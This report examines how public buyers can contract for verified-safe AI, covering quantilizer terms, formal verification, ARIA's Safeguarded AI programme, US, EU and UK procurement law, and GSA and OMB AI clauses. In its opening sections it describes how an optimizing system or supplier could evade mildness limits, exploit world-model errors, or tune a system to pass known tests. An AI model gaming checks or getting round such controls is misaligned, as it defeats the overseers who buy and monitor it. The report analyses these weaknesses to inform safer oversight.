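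A supplier could evade this term by adding its own preferred routes to the trusted source. It could also run the quantilizer ten times and keep the best result, which raises the ceiling from ten times the drivers' rate to as much as 100 times. Or it could split each journey into many small choices and quantilize each one, so that the factors multiply. To prevent this, the buyer would have to supply the source and freeze it, define a single choice as a complete journey, and forbid repeated draws.

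A cap on search is easier to write. The contract might allow the robot to compare no more than 1,000 routes before each trip, or to use no more than a second of computing time. An auditor can measure both if the software runs on the buyer's machines. But a supplier can do the searching beforehand, during training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network on positions that a conventional chess program had already evaluated. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast games against people without looking ahead. It would have counted as mild under a cap on search. Such a cap also places no limit on harm, because the first route the robot considers might be dangerous.

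The third possibility is to accept performance below the optimum. If the best possible performance is 100 packages an hour, the contract could require the supplier to aim for 90. The auditor has to know the optimum to check this, and finding it may require the sort of maximizer the buyer wanted to avoid. For delivery routes, a planning program could calculate an upper limit without controlling any robots, but for a task such as drafting a housing policy, nobody could say what 100% would be.

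Even a correctly measured gap can hide the wrong behaviour. A robot could run at top speed for 54 minutes of every hour and stand still for the other six. It would deliver 90 packages and be as dangerous as a maximizer for nine-tenths of the time.

Of the three, only the stated $q$ and trusted source provides a limit on harm, and it requires the most access to the supplier's software. A buyer could add a cap on computing time as an easy check against repeated draws. If a supplier won't reveal how its system chooses, the buyer would do better to specify outcomes and give up on requiring mildness.

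### What the specification leaves out

The main objection to all such contracts is that nobody can model an open-ended setting well enough. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a proof is about symbols, and becomes a claim about the physical world only through a model of that world. Dickson thinks adequate models are out of reach for the threats that worry people most. Proving that an AI system's output couldn't help cause a pandemic, for example, would require detailed data on the state of human bodies and a way to predict how new molecules would behave in them.

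Capable systems make omissions more dangerous because they don't encounter them at random. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system choosing the best plan tends to favour actions whose results its world model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the model wrongly rates one route in 1,000 as both fast and safe. A robot that chose at random would rarely take it, but a robot looking for the fastest permitted route might take it every time. A good average score for the model's predictions would not reveal the problem, so Wang and colleagues argue that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety.

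The specification can have gaps even if the model is perfect. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but this needs a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult for systems nobody can interpret.

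Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee rather than a false one. This works for the depot, where engineers can watch how often the model fails, but less well for rare or new dangers, because they have little experience from which to estimate its error.

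They also argue that an AI system that can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan must be able to predict the world accurately, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. For a buyer, this seems the weakest of their replies. An attacker needs to predict only one route to success, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. A predictive model inside a neural network is also of little use to an inspector who can't read it, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability. Their remedy is to allow for a set of possible behaviours, which keeps the model readable but makes the system more cautious. They also come close to Dickson's point when they concede that a perfect model of physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, since the answer depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data.

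The last reply, and the most useful for procurement, is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A supplier that relies on testing also assumes that the depot will stay much as it was during the tests, but doesn't have to write this down. If the contract lists the assumptions, the buyer can dispute them before signing and monitor them afterwards.

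An explicit list can still be incomplete. Ammann acknowledges in the call for proposals that specifications may be incomplete, that developers may overlook real attacks and that assumptions may fail in use. ARIA therefore pays a separate team of attackers (a red team) to look for what the proofs missed. A public buyer could do the same and make final payment depend on the result. With only a proof, the buyer would be relying on the supplier to have anticipated the ways the system could fail.

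### How ARIA changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the largest public attempt to turn these ideas into working products, and its recent history gives some idea of what contracts can soon specify. The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a system that would let powerful AI act only with mathematical guarantees. According to Ammann's record of past funding calls, ARIA intended to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning. Other teams would then apply the gatekeeper to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

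ARIA dropped the machine-learning part in November 2025, just before applications were due to close. Dalrymple told ARIA that the programme would more likely than not have selected no team. The £18 million went to verification tools instead.

The programme then moved from physical applications to cybersecurity in 2026. According to Ammann's programme page, ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This plan assumed that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available, which rapid progress proved wrong. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

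Dalrymple also preferred information technology because it gives faster feedback, which mattered if AI was going to change society sooner than expected. The change of course is only indirect evidence about what a contract can specify, because none of these reasons involves a failed attempt to specify a safe energy grid.

The choice of cybersecurity is more informative. Ammann argues that an attack through a network consists of bits sent through wires, so developers can in principle describe everything an attacker might send and prove how the software will respond. No one could similarly list everything a warehouse worker might do. The argument holds only if it excludes attacks such as those that trick staff into revealing passwords, exploit wrongly configured systems or use physical leaks such as a chip's power use. By the estimate in the call, purely technical attacks account for 30 to 40%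 of the cost of cyberattacks, so even a perfect proof would not reduce the rest.

ARIA planned to fund three to six teams of builders, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one red team. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and the builders then use the results to choose their next target. The builders receive research funding, so ARIA isn't buying a finished product from them. The red team has an ordinary service contract, with acceptance criteria and payments tied to each cycle.

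By late 2026, Ammann's programme had committed £22 million to eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is too early to say how reliable their proofs will be. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) says that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard", even as AI makes the proofs easier to find. The call is still open, and Ammann's team reviews applications every quarter.

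### Which products could come first

Two of the sample targets in Ammann's call concern AI directly, and both require proofs about the software around the model rather than the model itself. One is an output gate, a fixed series of checks that every message, command or request from an AI system would have to pass through. The developer would prove that no output can bypass the checks. This wouldn't show that the checks are effective, and the proof could hold even if a filter missed half of all dangerous requests.

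The other target is a secure environment for AI agents. Each agent would need an unforgeable permission for every file, tool or network address it uses. The specification assumes that an attacker may already control the agent, so the developer doesn't have to define good behaviour or predict what the agent will try.

A hospital could specify a safety guarantee in a contract without defining what makes a chatbot harmless. It might buy an ordinary language model to answer staff questions and require proof that the software around it gives the model no access to patient records. The procurement officer would have to list the permissions, name the hardware and supporting software that the proof assumes work correctly, and require a new check after each change to the enclosing software. The supplier could update the model as often as it liked without a new check, which removes much of the difficulty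 that trade associations see in frequent updates. The proof would not cover the model's answers, so the model could still give a nurse the wrong dose.

Controllers for confined physical settings look like the next candidates. The ACAS X work shows that engineers can prove outcomes for a small neural network when they can bound how everything around it moves. The medicine depot is harder because people share the floor, but the hospital can mark lanes, limit speeds and close off areas until the world model is roughly true. The buyer has much less control over a city street.

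Safety guarantees are hardest to specify for general-purpose assistants. A buyer can specify limits on what an assistant can access, or ask for bounds on narrow checks of its text, but cannot specify a guarantee that its advice will do no harm. For the advice, a contract would have to rely on tests and a safety case.

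## Whether procurement rules allow a higher price for safety

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the law usually allows a hospital to pay more for a safety guarantee in a contract, as long as it asks for the guarantee before suppliers make their offers and can explain why it needs one. The law gives less support for paying more when only one supplier can meet the requirement, or when the government's main aim is to create a market for other buyers.

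### The US rules after the overhaul

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for US federal purchasing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to simplify it. The FAR Council drafted new text for each part, and agencies adopted it through class deviations, which let them depart from the regulation for a whole class of contracts. By September 2026 virtually every federal agency had done this, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* by the law firm Wiley (2026).

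An officer who looks up the official code may therefore read the wrong rules. In March 2026 the codified FAR *Subpart 15.3* (2026) still contained the old text on choosing a winner, but Department of Energy officers had been following the new text since January under *PF 2026-20 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 15* (2026). OMB (2026), the White House budget office, calls the deviations temporary. The council is now turning them into permanent rules, and on 18 September 2026 it proposed a permanent Part 15, which covers negotiated contracts. Wiley notes that the council gave no date for a final version, so details could still change.

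The overhaul largely kept the basic choice between price and quality. According to the US Department of Transportation (DOT), it moved the two established award methods to a new place in Part 15 and added two more.

### How an agency may choose the winner

The FAR describes the aim of every award method as "best value." How that term applies to a safer but more expensive product depends on which method the agency picks.

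A higher-priced offer can win a best-value tradeoff only if its expected benefits merit the extra cost. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 15 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) requires the solicitation to list every factor that will affect the award, along with its relative importance. The solicitation must also state whether all the factors other than price, combined, are significantly more important than price, about equal to it, or significantly less important. A hospital that cares a lot about safety can make the non-price factors significantly more important than price.

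The official who makes the decision has to explain in writing what the government gets for any additional cost, but doesn't have to quantify the tradeoff. This helps a buyer of verified-safe AI, because nobody can say exactly what a lower risk of injury is worth. Still, the official can't just point to a higher score. In *Opti-Lite Optical* (1999), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputed awards, ruled against an agency that had mechanically compared total point scores without explaining why the better-rated offer was worth its higher price.

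Lowest price technically acceptable allows no such judgment, and Congress has restricted it because it can lead agencies to buy poor products. According to the Department of Energy text, a civilian agency may use it only if, among other conditions:

- it can describe its minimum requirements clearly and completely;
- it would gain little or nothing from an offer that exceeded them;
- the lowest price reflects the total cost, including operation and support.

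Civilian agencies must also avoid the method as far as practicable when mainly buying information technology services, cybersecurity services, health care services or protective equipment. A subscription to an AI assistant would probably count as an information technology service. Depot robots are goods, so only the general conditions apply to them. But an agency that values a collision proof would struggle to claim that it gains nothing from a better offer. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026) sets separate limits for military buyers under a different statute.

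One of the methods that the overhaul added to Part 15 gives price even less weight than a tradeoff does. The agency ranks all offers on quality and takes the best one, provided that its price is "fair and reasonable". This suits a buyer who has decided in advance that safety is worth any reasonable price. But suppliers will also know that undercutting each other won't help them, so I expect few agencies to risk using it where few suppliers compete.

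The other addition is the phased acquisition, in which an agency makes separate awards at different stages. A hospital that doesn't yet know how to describe its depot could first pay several firms to write a world model and a safety specification, then buy robots from whichever firm wrote the best ones.

If a supplier offers an unrequested proof and the agency wants it, the officer has to amend the solicitation so that rivals can respond. If the change is so large that other firms would probably have bid, the officer has to cancel the solicitation and start again. Even where the solicitation promises credit for exceeding the minimum, under the Department of Energy text a negotiator may suggest that a supplier remove the excess and cut its price, so a firm that had spent heavily on a proof could be told that its offer would do better without it.

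### Making the guarantee compulsory

An agency can avoid the tradeoff by making the guarantee a minimum requirement, but this excludes suppliers who can't meet it, so it needs its own justification. Under the U.S. Code's *Planning and solicitation requirements*, a solicitation may restrict competition only as far as the agency's needs require or another law allows. The depot needs to protect people who share the floor with robots. Requiring a proof that covers collisions would fit that need better than requiring the supplier to verify all its software.

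The rules also limit how agencies can state a requirement. Thompson Hine's *FAR Part 11*, a law firm's guide to the revised part on describing needs, explains that agencies must state their needs as functions, performance or essential physical characteristics. A limit on a robot's speed when it touches someone is a performance requirement, but requiring the robot to be a quantilizer prescribes a design and is harder to defend. The hospital could instead require that the robot take no route more than ten times as often as human drivers did.

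Agencies must also prefer commercial products where practicable. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 11* (Koses, 2025) lists this preference among the rules that remain at GSA after the overhaul. The deviation removed the requirements for "brand name or equal" descriptions, which name a product but allow equivalents. It also removed a standard provision on alternatives to standards that only the government uses. Officers may have to write their own terms on these points. A hospital that required a government-written proof format would be wise to let bidders offer another one.

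Courts can enforce the preference for commercial products. In *Palantir USG v. United States* (2018), a federal appeals court ruled against the US Army because it had sought a contractor to develop a new intelligence system without properly determining whether commercial software could meet its needs. An agency that ordered a specially verified AI system without considering ordinary commercial ones could lose for the same reason.

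The preference for commercial products doesn't require an agency to accept one that fails to meet a real need. A verified robot controller on general sale could itself be a commercial product.

### Protests, and how GAO judges a requirement

A bid protest is a formal complaint that an agency broke the procurement rules. Suppliers can file one with the agency, GAO or the US Court of Federal Claims. A protest at GAO usually stops the purchase until GAO decides, which takes up to 100 days. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always accept its recommendation. A supplier that objects to a requirement has to protest before offers are due.

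In June 2026 the FAR council proposed changes to make complaints to the agency more attractive. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), the protester would receive an edited copy of the document explaining the award where an independent review is available. A losing supplier could then check whether the agency had given a convincing reason for paying more.

When a supplier argues that a requirement is too restrictive, the agency must show that it is reasonably necessary. GAO asks whether the agency's explanation can "withstand logical scrutiny". Wifcon's *FAR 11.002 (a) (1)*, a private compilation of GAO decisions, shows that agencies have more discretion than usual when a purchase concerns human safety. A requirement isn't improper just because a supplier can't meet it, and it may match one firm's existing product if the agency needs what that product does.

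In one dispute in the compilation, the US government required gauges on aircraft that drop fire retardant to measure the retardant to within 10 gallons. A supplier, Simplex, called this excessive and proposed a tolerance of 3%, which it considered better value. The retardant weighs 9.1 pounds a gallon, so the requirement allowed an error of 91 pounds, while Simplex's alternative allowed 105 gallons, or about 956 pounds. The agency explained that such differences matter to an aircraft in flight, and GAO upheld the requirement.

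GAO also gave the Army latitude in a 2017 case about training soldiers to purify water. The Army required the programme manager to have a bachelor's degree in any subject and ten years of relevant experience. The protester's deputy manager had more than 30 years of experience but no degree. GAO accepted the degree as a reasonable proxy for critical thinking and writing skills.

By analogy, a hospital could defend a proof as evidence of low collision risk without showing that every unproved robot is dangerous. The analogy is imperfect because neither case involved software, and requiring a formal proof may exclude far more of the market than requiring a degree or a better gauge. The hospital's explanation would be strongest where testing can't establish the required failure rate in a reasonable time, and weak if the hospital already ran unverified robots in similar depots without trouble.

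Protests work better for suppliers who want fewer requirements than for those who want more. According to Wifcon, GAO generally refuses to hear protests that ask for a more restrictive competition. The maker of a verified robot therefore can't normally use a protest to make a hospital require proof. It has to persuade the hospital while officials are still writing the solicitation.

### Two offers for the same depot

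Suppose a US veterans' hospital gets two offers for depot robots. The ordinary robots cost $1 million and move 100 packages an hour. The verified ones cost $1.3 million, move 90, and come with a proof covering collisions. The hospital needs at least 80 packages an hour. These figures are invented.

The hospital's safety staff expect the ordinary robots to cause 2.5 injuries over ten years and the verified ones 0.5. Each injury costs the hospital $250,000, so the verified robots would save $500,000. Their slower deliveries would cost $100,000 in staff time. The net saving of $400,000 would exceed the $300,000 purchase premium.

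| Role of the guarantee in the solicitation | Best-value tradeoff | Lowest price technically acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | Ordinary robots, $1 million | Ordinary robots, $1 million |
| An evaluation factor | Verified robots, $1.3 million, if the hospital justifies the premium | Not available, because this method gives no credit above the minimum |
| A minimum requirement | Verified robots, $1.3 million | Verified robots, $1.3 million |

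The tradeoff could reverse in a busier depot. If slower deliveries cost $300,000, the benefit would fall to $200,000, less than the premium. An official could still choose the verified robots by explaining that an injury matters beyond its cost to the hospital, but the choice would be harder to justify.

If the hospital makes the guarantee a minimum requirement, it doesn't need to justify paying $300,000 more, because the ordinary robots no longer qualify. It still has to show that $1.3 million is a fair price, and to defend the requirement if the maker of the ordinary robots protests. The award method matters again if another supplier of verified robots bids. Suppose its robots cost $1.5 million and its proof also covers dropped loads. The hospital could pay the extra $200,000 under a tradeoff, but would have to buy the $1.3 million robots under lowest price technically acceptable.

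### If only one supplier can qualify

The hospital can still hold an open competition even if it expects only one verified offer. Buying directly from that supplier is harder. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 33* (2023) allows a direct purchase when only one responsible source exists and "no other type of property or services" will meet the need. The hospital would have to explain why ordinary robots behind a fence, or human porters, wouldn't keep staff safe enough.

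The price is the larger problem. If the only qualified supplier raises it from $1.3 million to $2 million, the officer has to decide whether the new price is fair and reasonable. The officer can compare it with earlier sales and ask for some supporting data, but US law generally exempts sellers of commercial products from providing the certified cost data that agencies can demand for other purchases. The hospital may reject the offer, but it would then have no robots.

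Making the guarantee an evaluation factor would keep the ordinary robots in the competition and limit what the verified supplier could charge. With a benefit of $400,000, the hospital could justify paying up to about $1.4 million on those figures, and would need another reason to pay more. A tradeoff therefore seems safer than requiring the guarantee until at least two suppliers can provide it.

The U.S. Code also lets an agency exclude a particular supplier from a competition to establish an alternative one, for example to meet a critical need for safety supplies. The agency head must decide this separately for each purchase. Until September 2027, a pilot programme also lets GSA and the Department of Homeland Security invite proposals for innovative commercial products through a general call, with contracts worth up to $25 million. The programme might suit a first verified product whose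 exact form the agency can't specify in advance.

### European Union law

The EU's main procurement directive, from 2014, requires public buyers to choose the "most economically advantageous tender". They can judge this on price alone, on total cost, or on price and quality together, although member states may forbid price-only awards. Buyers normally publish the weight of each criterion, so the premium they will accept is easier to calculate than in the US.

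With the same offers in euros, the hospital might give 60 points for price, 20 for speed and 20 for the guarantee. The cheapest offer gets full marks for price and the fastest gets full marks for speed, while the others get points in proportion. The ordinary robots score 60 for price and 20 for speed, or 80 in total. The verified ones score about 46 for price, 18 for speed and 20 for the guarantee, so they win with 84. If price counted for 65 points and the guarantee for 15, the ordinary robots would win by 85 to 83.

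Each criterion must be linked to the subject matter of the contract. A criterion can cover how the supplier makes the product, so a hospital may reward a supplier for formally verifying the robots it delivers. The hospital can't reward the supplier for verifying products sold to other customers, or for having a good general policy on AI safety.

The EU's Court of Justice has allowed buyers to give non-price criteria substantial weight. In a 2002 case about buses in Helsinki, it accepted extra points for low emissions and noise even though few operators could earn them. In *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), it accepted in principle a 45% weight for renewable electricity in an Austrian contract. But it rejected the criterion as written, partly because the buyer could not effectively verify suppliers' claims. A public buyer could face the same objection if it gave points for an AI safety guarantee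 without being able to check the proof.

A buyer may require a label as evidence, so it could ask for one if an independent body certified verified-safe AI. The label must be open to all suppliers, and its conditions must be objective, concern the product, and be set by a body that the company applying for the label doesn't control. The buyer has to accept equivalent labels, so a hospital couldn't insist on one company's verifier if another produced an equally good proof. The buyer must also consider other evidence from a supplier that couldn't get the label in time through no fault of its own.

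The directive also permits life-cycle costing, in which the buyer compares costs over the product's life. The hospital could count maintenance and the expense of dealing with accidents, as long as it published its method. The directive provides for costs that fall on outsiders only if they are environmental, so harm to a visitor that costs the hospital nothing would have to count under a quality criterion.

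A buyer may negotiate directly with a supplier if, for technical reasons, no other supplier can provide the product. This is allowed only if there is no reasonable substitute and the buyer did not create the monopoly by drawing the requirements too narrowly. The European Commission scheduled a revision of the procurement directives for 2026, partly to let buyers favour European products in strategic sectors. That preference could help a European verification industry but would also reduce the number of firms that can compete.

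### The United Kingdom and the World Trade Organization

Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, buyers choose the "most advantageous tender" rather than the "most economically advantageous tender". Award criteria must relate to the contract, be clear and measurable, and be proportionate to the contract's complexity and cost. Requiring a full formal proof of safety might be proportionate for robots moving among hospital staff, but hard to justify for software that schedules meetings.

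British buyers must also specify performance or function rather than design where appropriate. The Act permits direct awards when only one supplier can do the work for technical reasons and no reasonable alternative exists. Another exception covers prototypes and novel products that a buyer wants to test or develop. The health service could use that exception to pay for a first verified depot, but buying robots for 200 depots would be a different kind of contract.

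The US, EU and UK rules resemble each other partly because all three have joined the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. The agreement covers purchases above certain values by the public bodies that each member has listed. Technical specifications must not create unnecessary obstacles to international trade. Buyers should describe performance where appropriate and use international standards where they exist. If buyers can describe a product precisely only by naming a brand, they must accept equivalents.

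The agreement allows measures needed to protect human life or health, so it doesn't rule out a compulsory safety guarantee. The guarantee would be a problem if only a domestic laboratory could approve the proof, or if the specification followed a national standard when a suitable international one existed. A published proof format that any competent laboratory could check would be easier to defend.

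### Which routes are open

Public buyers can pay more for a safety guarantee if they announced it as an evaluation factor, and they can make it compulsory where a specific danger justifies it. They can also pay for development when no suitable product exists. They can't reward a proof they never asked for, demand safety work unrelated to the purchase, or insist on one verifier when others are adequate. They can in principle lawfully buy mild optimization, but their legal position is stronger if they specify a measurable limit on behaviour.

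Under US law, a government has a weaker case for a restrictive safety requirement when its goal is to create a market. A hospital can pay to protect its own staff, but it doesn't need a restrictive requirement just because private warehouses might later buy the same robots. An agency would need authority from Congress to restrict its purchases for that purpose.

Congress could grant this authority as a price preference. Under the rules that implement the Buy American Act, a civilian agency generally adds 20% to a foreign offer's price when comparing it with an offer from a large domestic firm, or 30% if the domestic firm is small. The agency pays the actual price, so the addition affects only which offer wins. If an agency added 20% to offers of unverified robots, the $1 million offer would count as $1.2 million and still beat the verified one at $1.3 million. The preference would have to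 exceed 30% to change the result.

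## What the US government asks of AI suppliers and what it pays

US agencies now write contracts with rules about how an AI model behaves. They can test a model on questions its supplier has never seen, require the supplier to warn them when its safeguards get weaker, and stop using it. But the current government-wide guidance doesn't require a proof of safety or offer a higher price for stronger evidence of it. In its best-known AI deals, the government has sought discounts.

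### Testing before and after the award

In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18 (2024), with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The new memorandum applies to solicitations from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that an agency extends after that date.

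M-25-22 covers systems with AI built into them, so it applies to robots as well as chatbots. It leaves out common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. It also exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system, so it doesn't cover some uses where a failure could do the most harm.

Suppose a US veterans' hospital wants robots for its medicine depot. A team of officials first lists the likely risks and decides whether the use is "high-impact". That category includes AI whose output is the main basis for actions that significantly affect human life or well-being. Robots that can run into staff would probably qualify. The hospital then tells bidders what documentation it will need, including the information about the system required to complete an AI impact assessment.

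Before choosing a winner, the hospital must test the offered robots as far as practicable. The contract must let it keep testing them, for example every three or six months. The hospital must use data it has defined for its own evaluations. The data should resemble real conditions and be hidden from the supplier. A supplier that knew the test scenarios could tune its robots to pass without making them safer in other situations.

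Hidden tests are the most demanding evidence in M-25-22, but they can only show so much. Suppose the hospital also buys a language model to answer nurses' questions, and tries $n$ hidden questions without getting a dangerous answer. If the questions are a random sample of what nurses ask, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate $p$ of dangerous answers satisfies

$$p \;\le\; 1-0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

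With 3,000 questions, the limit is about one in 1,000. If nurses ask 2,000 questions a day, that still allows two dangerous answers a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million questions, and someone would have to judge every answer. The calculation doesn't hold if nurses start asking different questions or someone deliberately looks for questions that produce dangerous answers.

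An agency may leave the testing to the supplier if it monitors the work closely. It must then require results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, if practicable. This option partly supports the complaint in Lawfare that federal guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves.

Vought also encourages agencies to set performance standards for updates. Either a new version would have to meet the standard before going into use, or the supplier would have to restore the old version if the new one failed. Suppose the old model gave 10 dangerous answers to 2,000 hidden questions and the new one gives 20. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two equally safe versions about once in 15 comparisons. The hospital could avoid an argument by setting a limit in advance, such as 15 dangerous answers in 2,000.

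M-25-22 doesn't encourage officials to pay more for any of this. It presents competition as a way to get the best systems "at lower cost to the taxpayer". The contract incentives it lets agencies offer are for performance and for working well with other systems. A hospital could probably count fewer robot collisions as better performance and pay a bonus for that. It would first have to check that its measure was reliable, because a robot that moved fewer packages would also collide less.

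### Truthfulness and neutrality as contract terms

OMB's next memorandum concerns the content of a model's answers. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which OMB implemented in December with M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum applies to every large language model that an agency buys, however the agency uses it. National security systems are again exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules there too.

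The memorandum sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers to favour an ideology. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

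Agencies have to request at least four things from the supplier:

- the developer's policy on acceptable uses;
- a model card or a similar document, which usually summarizes how the developer trained the model, what risks it identified and how the model scored on standard tests;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency can ask for more, such as the results of the supplier's bias tests, the model's standing instructions, or the kinds of output that safety filters block. But these requests should bear directly on the two principles. The hospital might learn something about dangerous medical advice from a model card, but M-26-04 gives it little basis for asking further questions about such advice.

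OMB's method of enforcing the principles may be more useful to a buyer of verified-safe AI than the principles themselves. Agencies should state in the contract that the relevant requirements are material to a supplier's eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a failure. A later memorandum could make a safety guarantee material in the same way.

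A footnote in M-26-04 also lets agencies use the disclosures to compare offers, if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. The hospital could then give credit for better safety evidence in a best-value tradeoff, using documents it has to collect anyway.

M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless the OMB director decides otherwise. The expiry date matters less when the requirement is for a model card, which many developers already publish, than it would if the requirement were for a proof. A developer that expected to spend three years verifying a product couldn't count on a two-year requirement still being in force when the product was ready to sell.

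### How the GSA clause changed

GSA spent much of 2026 turning this guidance into a standard contract clause, number 552.239-7001. The first public draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and covered every kind of AI. It gave the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred systems from refusing requests based on a supplier's own policies, a provision EFF criticized.

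The same draft would have required suppliers to report any change that weakened a system's guardrails, which are built-in limits such as a refusal to explain how to make a poison. Yet suppliers would also have had to remove guardrails that were based on their own policies. GSA added that suppliers wouldn't have to retrain their models, which left it unclear what they should do about refusals a model had learned in training.

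The March draft let the agency and the supplier agree on different licence terms for a particular order, so a hospital that wanted firm limits could have kept a refusal if the supplier wanted it too.

GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June, which the trade associations criticized in August. According to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a comparison of the two drafts by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the new version covered only language models that process government data. It let the government use a model only for the purposes in the contract, and it gave suppliers written notice and a chance to correct problems before they owed anything for breaking the neutrality rules. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, says GSA intended the clause for its government-wide contracts, which other agencies also buy from.

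The final version came out at the end of September as a class deviation. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to from 19 October. It remains in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports several terms that affect safety:

- The government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses.
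- The supplier has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens guardrails or other limits on behaviour.
- The government may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed this only until the supplier fixed the problem.
- If the government ends the contract for cause, the supplier's liability for the cost of removing the system stops at 25% of the affected order.

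The right to suspend is the strongest of these terms for a worried buyer, because the buyer can use it without proving a breach. The liability term is weaker, because on a $1 million order the supplier would pay at most $250,000 towards removing its system, and that payment would not compensate a patient who received the wrong dose.

Seven days' notice also protects the hospital less than it seems to, because in the March draft the seven days began when the supplier identified the change. The hospital could have been using the weaker version for some time before it found out. Early access to new versions would help more. Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the final clause combines notice of changes with access to the successor model and testing by the buyer. The March draft required suppliers to make reasonable efforts to offer this access for at least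 30 days before replacing a model with a major new version, or 15 days for a minor one. The hospital could use that time to run its hidden questions.

The final clause wouldn't cover most depot robots. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause applies when language-model features are a material part of what the government is buying. M-25-22 would still apply to a robot with another kind of controller, but the hospital would have to write its own terms on assessment, notice and suspension.

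The clause may also be missing from some contracts. Agencies place many orders through GSA's schedule, a set of long-term contracts with agreed terms that GSA updates in periodic "refreshes". In March, GSA postponed the clause to Refresh 32, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). By October, Wiley reported that GSA intended to include it in Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November. Given the earlier delays, the planned date doesn't establish that the clause was added, so a buyer would need to check the supplier's current schedule contract.

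### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October. As Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, John Tenaglia, a senior contracting official, told military buyers they must comply with the executive order and M-26-04. Tenaglia's memorandum came with three templates. Buyers use one to choose which disclosures they need, another to tell suppliers what documents to submit, and a third to put the requirements into the contract. Each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risks of a particular purchase.

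These documents have to show that a model follows the truth-seeking and neutrality principles. The Pentagon's separate work on formal methods, which Shull presented in May, could lead to much stricter demands on ordinary military software. If both efforts continue as they are, the department could require a proof that a program has no memory errors but only a model card for the language model running inside it.

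### Documents and tests, but no proofs

The four texts give a government buyer considerable power over a supplier, but through documents, tests and the threat of losing the contract.

| Text | What the supplier provides | What the agency can check | If the system falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | A description of the system and of the supplier's testing | Performance and risks, using hidden data | Optional terms requiring a fix or a return to the old version |
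| M-26-04 | Use policy, model card or similar, user guidance, a way to report problems | Whether the disclosures show compliance with the two principles | Termination if the supplier refuses to correct the problem |
| GSA clause | Documents on request, and notice of weakened guardrails | Bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, using automated assessments | Suspension at any time, or termination |
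| Pentagon templates | Documents on truth-seeking and neutrality | Whether the documents are sufficient | Contract terms adapted to the purchase |

Most of the checks in the table would fall between levels 1 and 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers, on which strong guarantees begin at level 8.

Some of the requirements are also too vague for anyone to prove that a model meets them, such as the clause letting the government assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), a report on reactions to the final clause, EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, objects that nobody can tell exactly what this means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final version a significant improvement, but expects that officials could still interpret its language on accuracy and objectivity to suit a political agenda. A verifier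 couldn't work with such terms, because it needs a rule that determines whether any given output is allowed.

The duty to report weakened guardrails would be easier to make precise. A supplier now has to decide for itself whether a change is material. The hospital could use its order to list the safeguards it cares about and how it will measure each one. For example, it might require the supplier to report any update after which the model answers more than five of 1,000 test requests for lethal doses.

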